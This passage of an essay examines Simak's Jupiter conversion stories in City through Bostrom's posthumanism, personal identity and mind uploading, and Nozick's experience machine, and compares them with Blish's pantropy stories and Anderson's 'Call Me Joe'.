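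Bostrom also tells a story about a tribe that has always lived in a deep valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and the sea, and comes down to suggest that so much country must hold something valuable. Fowler is in the sage's position in "Paradise", but his task is harder. The tribe could climb the ridge and look without changing, but nobody can see Jupiter as Fowler does without first becoming a Loper. The sage's argument also can't show that any particular place is worth moving to. Bostrom grants that some posthuman lives would be wretched, so the people of "Paradise" need Fowler's evidence that a Loper's life is good.

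None of this answers Tyler Webster's objection that the human race would end. Bostrom deliberately sets aside whether posthumans would be bad for society, and defends only the claims that their lives could be good and that people could gain by becoming posthuman. One of his examples does give Webster a reason to stay at home himself. A Mr Bloggs is so devoted to his wife, who does not want him to become posthuman, that going against her would be worse for him than staying as he is. Webster is attached to the human race in much the same way. That could make Jupiter a bad choice for him, but it gives him no right to hide it from anyone else.

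### Is the Loper still Fowler?

Fowler benefits from a better life only if he is the one living it. In another of Bostrom's examples, Joe Bloggs may agree that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than his own. But Bloggs would gain nothing by turning into Haydn if he lost his memories, goals and character in the process, because he would no longer exist to benefit. A person who became posthuman could keep these things, and Bostrom lists seven conditions under which the case that the person survives would be strongest.

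Fowler meets some of Bostrom's conditions. He chose to go, he keeps his memories and many of his old dispositions, and he gains abilities. But Bostrom would like the change to be gradual, and the converter does it all at once. He would also like people to be able to use their old capacities from time to time, which Fowler can do only by becoming a man again. Fowler loses touch with everyone he knew except his dog, although families who left together in the exodus would have kept more of their ties. The last condition is that the change should fit the person's life story, and Fowler meets it surprisingly well, since he set out to open Jupiter to mankind and eventually does.

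Bostrom does not insist on all seven. He thinks people should not judge technological change more strictly than emigration or religious conversion, which can also be sudden and make someone lose his friends. He adds that an adult differs greatly from the infant he was, yet people don't think growing up is bad for the child. By that standard, Fowler survives becoming a Loper.

Towser is a harder case than Fowler because he changes more. He becomes able to talk and reason, and he never chose to go. But he remembers his life in the dome, is still devoted to Fowler, and says he was talking to him all along. If so, the change is mainly that Fowler can now understand him. The comparison with infancy also suits Towser better, since a child too begins without speech and is the same individual after learning it. Most readers will accept that the Loper racing to the waterfall is Towser, and they can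 then hardly deny that the other Loper is Fowler, who changed less.

### Conversion and uploading

All of this evidence comes from memory and character, which a perfect replica of Fowler would share. The same worry applies to mind uploading, the imagined transfer or copying of a person's mind from a brain to a computer. Glenn (2016), in *Golden Age Sci-Fi 75 (13)*, hints at a connection when he calls the exodus "singularity-ish". The singularity is an imagined point at which technology, usually self-improving machines, changes life in ways no one can predict. The word fits the size of the break with human life but not its cause, because Simak's converter does not improve itself and it produces the body of an animal that already lived on Jupiter.

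Fowler exchanges one living body for another, whereas an upload would run on a computer. Philosophers disagree about whether such a computer would feel anything. Few people doubt that an animal with a working brain can feel, so there is much less reason to wonder whether a Loper does.

The converter also turns one man into one Loper, without leaving a second Fowler in the dome. Uploading, as people usually imagine it, means scanning a brain and recreating it in a computer. Suppose the scan doesn't harm the man's brain. The copy remembers his whole life, but he is still lying on the table, and if he dies the next day, the copy's survival will be little comfort to him. If the scan destroyed his brain, only the copy would remain, but it is hard to see how killing the original could turn the copy into him.

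This is a strong reason to doubt that people would survive uploading, but it does not apply to Fowler if the converter reworks his original body. Simak says too little about the machine for us to know whether it does. If it takes him apart and builds a Loper from the biologists' data, conversion is much closer to copying. Even if it reworks his body, anyone who thinks a person is his brain has reason to doubt that Fowler survives, because a Loper's brain must be very different from a man's. But a caterpillar's body also breaks down a good deal as it becomes a butterfly, and people still call it the same animal.

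Fowler returns to human form with five years of memories from Jupiter. An upload whose original brain was gone would need somebody to build him a new one. If the original brain were still alive, nobody would need to be brought back. Someone could switch off the copy, and the man would carry on without knowing what it had done. Fowler's return is better than either case, but it does not prove that he survived. His memories came through the converter twice, but a replica of a replica would be just as sure that he was Fowler.

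An upload could live in a simulation as pleasant as its programmers made it, or control a robot in the real world. Either way, the upload would depend on a computer that somebody has to power and repair. Lopers live on a real planet that nobody designed to please them, and they need no machines. The people in Dome No. 3 depend on machines, so in this respect they are more like uploads than the Lopers are. The closest thing in *City* to life in a simulation is the Sleep in Geneva, which Glenn calls "virtual reality-like".

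An upload would be easier to question than a Loper because it could talk to its family from the first minute, whereas the Lopers send no word until Fowler goes back. His friends can then test his memory and watch how he behaves, as an upload's family could, but neither method would show whether the original person had survived or a very good replacement had taken their place.

Fowler probably survives becoming a Loper. People who think survival depends only on memory and character should say the same of an upload, provided a computer can have a mind. But those who think survival requires a continuous living body can accept that Fowler survives and deny that an upload would, so the exodus supports uploading less than it first seems to.

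### Is it "hedonistic suicide"?

Sýkora discusses the exodus as "hedonistic suicide" and brings in two thinkers who disagree about how far people will go for pleasure. One is the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who described an "experience machine" in 1974. It would give people any experience they liked while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought people have good reason not to plug in for life. They want to do things and not merely feel as if they were doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality that human beings did not make.

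The other is the biochemist Ladislav Kováč, who expects most people to choose the machine. In *Closing Human Evolution* (2015) he argues that humans seek pleasure by nature and need more and more of it to be satisfied. He predicts that they will therefore give virtual pleasures the energy that used to go into having children, and the species will end. Kováč calls this scientific reflection, not science fiction. Sýkora suggests that it may give Simak's story some scientific support.

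It lends very little support, because Kováč's prediction has an obvious gap. People who prefer children to virtual pleasures will leave more descendants, who will tend to share the preference, so the species ends only if nearly everybody chooses the pleasures. Simak leaves some people in the woods, and their kind outlasts Geneva by thousands of years.

Kováč's description also fits Geneva much better than Jupiter, because the people who spend their lives in artificial worlds and dreams are those who stayed behind. If pleasure always wears off, Fowler should be bored after five years, but he is not.

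Fowler's life on Jupiter passes all three of Nozick's tests. He actually runs to the waterfall, he has become a different kind of being, and he perceives more of the world. His formula for a pressure-proof metal will work or fail regardless of how he feels about it. The converter is much less like Nozick's experience machine than his "transformation machine", which would turn people into whatever sort of person they wished to be.

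Sýkora is right that pleasure plays a large part. Webster thinks of Jupiter as "Heaven for the asking!", and few people would go there for wisdom if it made them miserable. But Fowler mentions "a sharper mind" along with his exhilaration. He most dislikes the ignorance and loneliness of his old life, and one of the first things he gains is a conversation with his dog. Even for readers who accept the word "suicide", "hedonistic" leaves out too much of this.

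### Can liking the change justify it?

Fowler's refusal to return at the end of "Desertion" proves little by itself. A machine that did nothing except make people want to stay as it had left them would also produce contented men who refused to come home.

Bostrom acknowledges that a thing may not be valuable even if everyone best placed to judge it wants it. He mentions a theory on which something is valuable for a person if they would value it when perfectly rational, informed and acquainted with it. Fowler is better acquainted with both lives than almost anyone, but nobody knows whether the converter impaired his judgement.

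Bostrom points out that many able-bodied people believe life as a paraplegic would not be worth living, while most people who have become paraplegic find that it is. He concludes that people who have lived a kind of life are usually its best judges. That seems right, but the example also shows how well people adapt to the bodies they have, so a Loper's contentment is weak evidence that his new body is better than his old one. Webster is no more neutral than a Loper, though, since he came to love human life by living it.

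Fowler has a better defence of becoming a Loper than that it made him content. In "Paradise" he is a man again and still prefers Jupiter, so his preference does not depend on having a Loper's brain. This is not conclusive, since a recovered addict may also still crave the drug. More importantly, he can defend the change by standards he held before it, because conversion gives him things he already wanted, such as knowledge of Jupiter and the company of his dog, now free of fleas and old age.

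If the converter gave Fowler his new delight in ammonia waterfalls, that delight is a good reason to stay on Jupiter, but it can't be the whole reason for going. Bostrom compares people now to children who can't see why adults care so much about romantic love. Adults are right not to regret having learned to care about it. But unlike children entering puberty, the people of "Paradise" have to choose whether to change, and they need a reason that makes sense to them while they are still human.

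### Other people remade for other worlds

The science fiction writer James Blish used the word "pantropy" for changing people to suit a planet instead of changing the planet to suit people. He collected his stories about it in *The Seedling Stars* (1957). In one of them, the authorities send a modified man to infiltrate a pantropy project, but he learns that they lied to him and changes sides. Like Simak's characters, he deserts, but anyone in an unmodified body could understand his reason.

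The story closest to "Desertion" is Poul Anderson's "Call Me Joe", which appeared in *Astounding* in April 1957. Ed Anglesey, a bad-tempered man who uses a wheelchair, sits in a station orbiting Jupiter and telepathically controls an artificial creature on the surface. His equipment keeps burning out because he is afraid of leaving Jupiter, though the expert who investigates suspects that some part of his mind is afraid of the planet itself. As in Dome No. 3, the people in charge look for a fault or a danger and overlook the possibility that their man is happy down there.

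Anderson makes that happiness much easier to explain. Anglesey's human life is cramped and friendless, and on Jupiter he has a strong, healthy body. The expert imagines that disabled and elderly people will one day volunteer for the same exchange. That reasoning would explain Towser's choice but not Fowler's, since Fowler ran a dome, had no such troubles and still preferred to be a Loper. Simak therefore makes the larger claim that even a good human life is not worth returning to. Anderson's creatures are no cleverer than people, and the expert expects the volunteers to enjoy simple lives as animals, so they would not be posthuman in mind.

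Anglesey's survival is more doubtful than Fowler's. The creature develops its own mind, and Anglesey's shrinks as the creature's grows. By the end, his human body is brain-dead and the creature has run off into the wilderness. The expert believes Anglesey was glad to be absorbed, but Anglesey, unlike Fowler, can't come back to confirm it.
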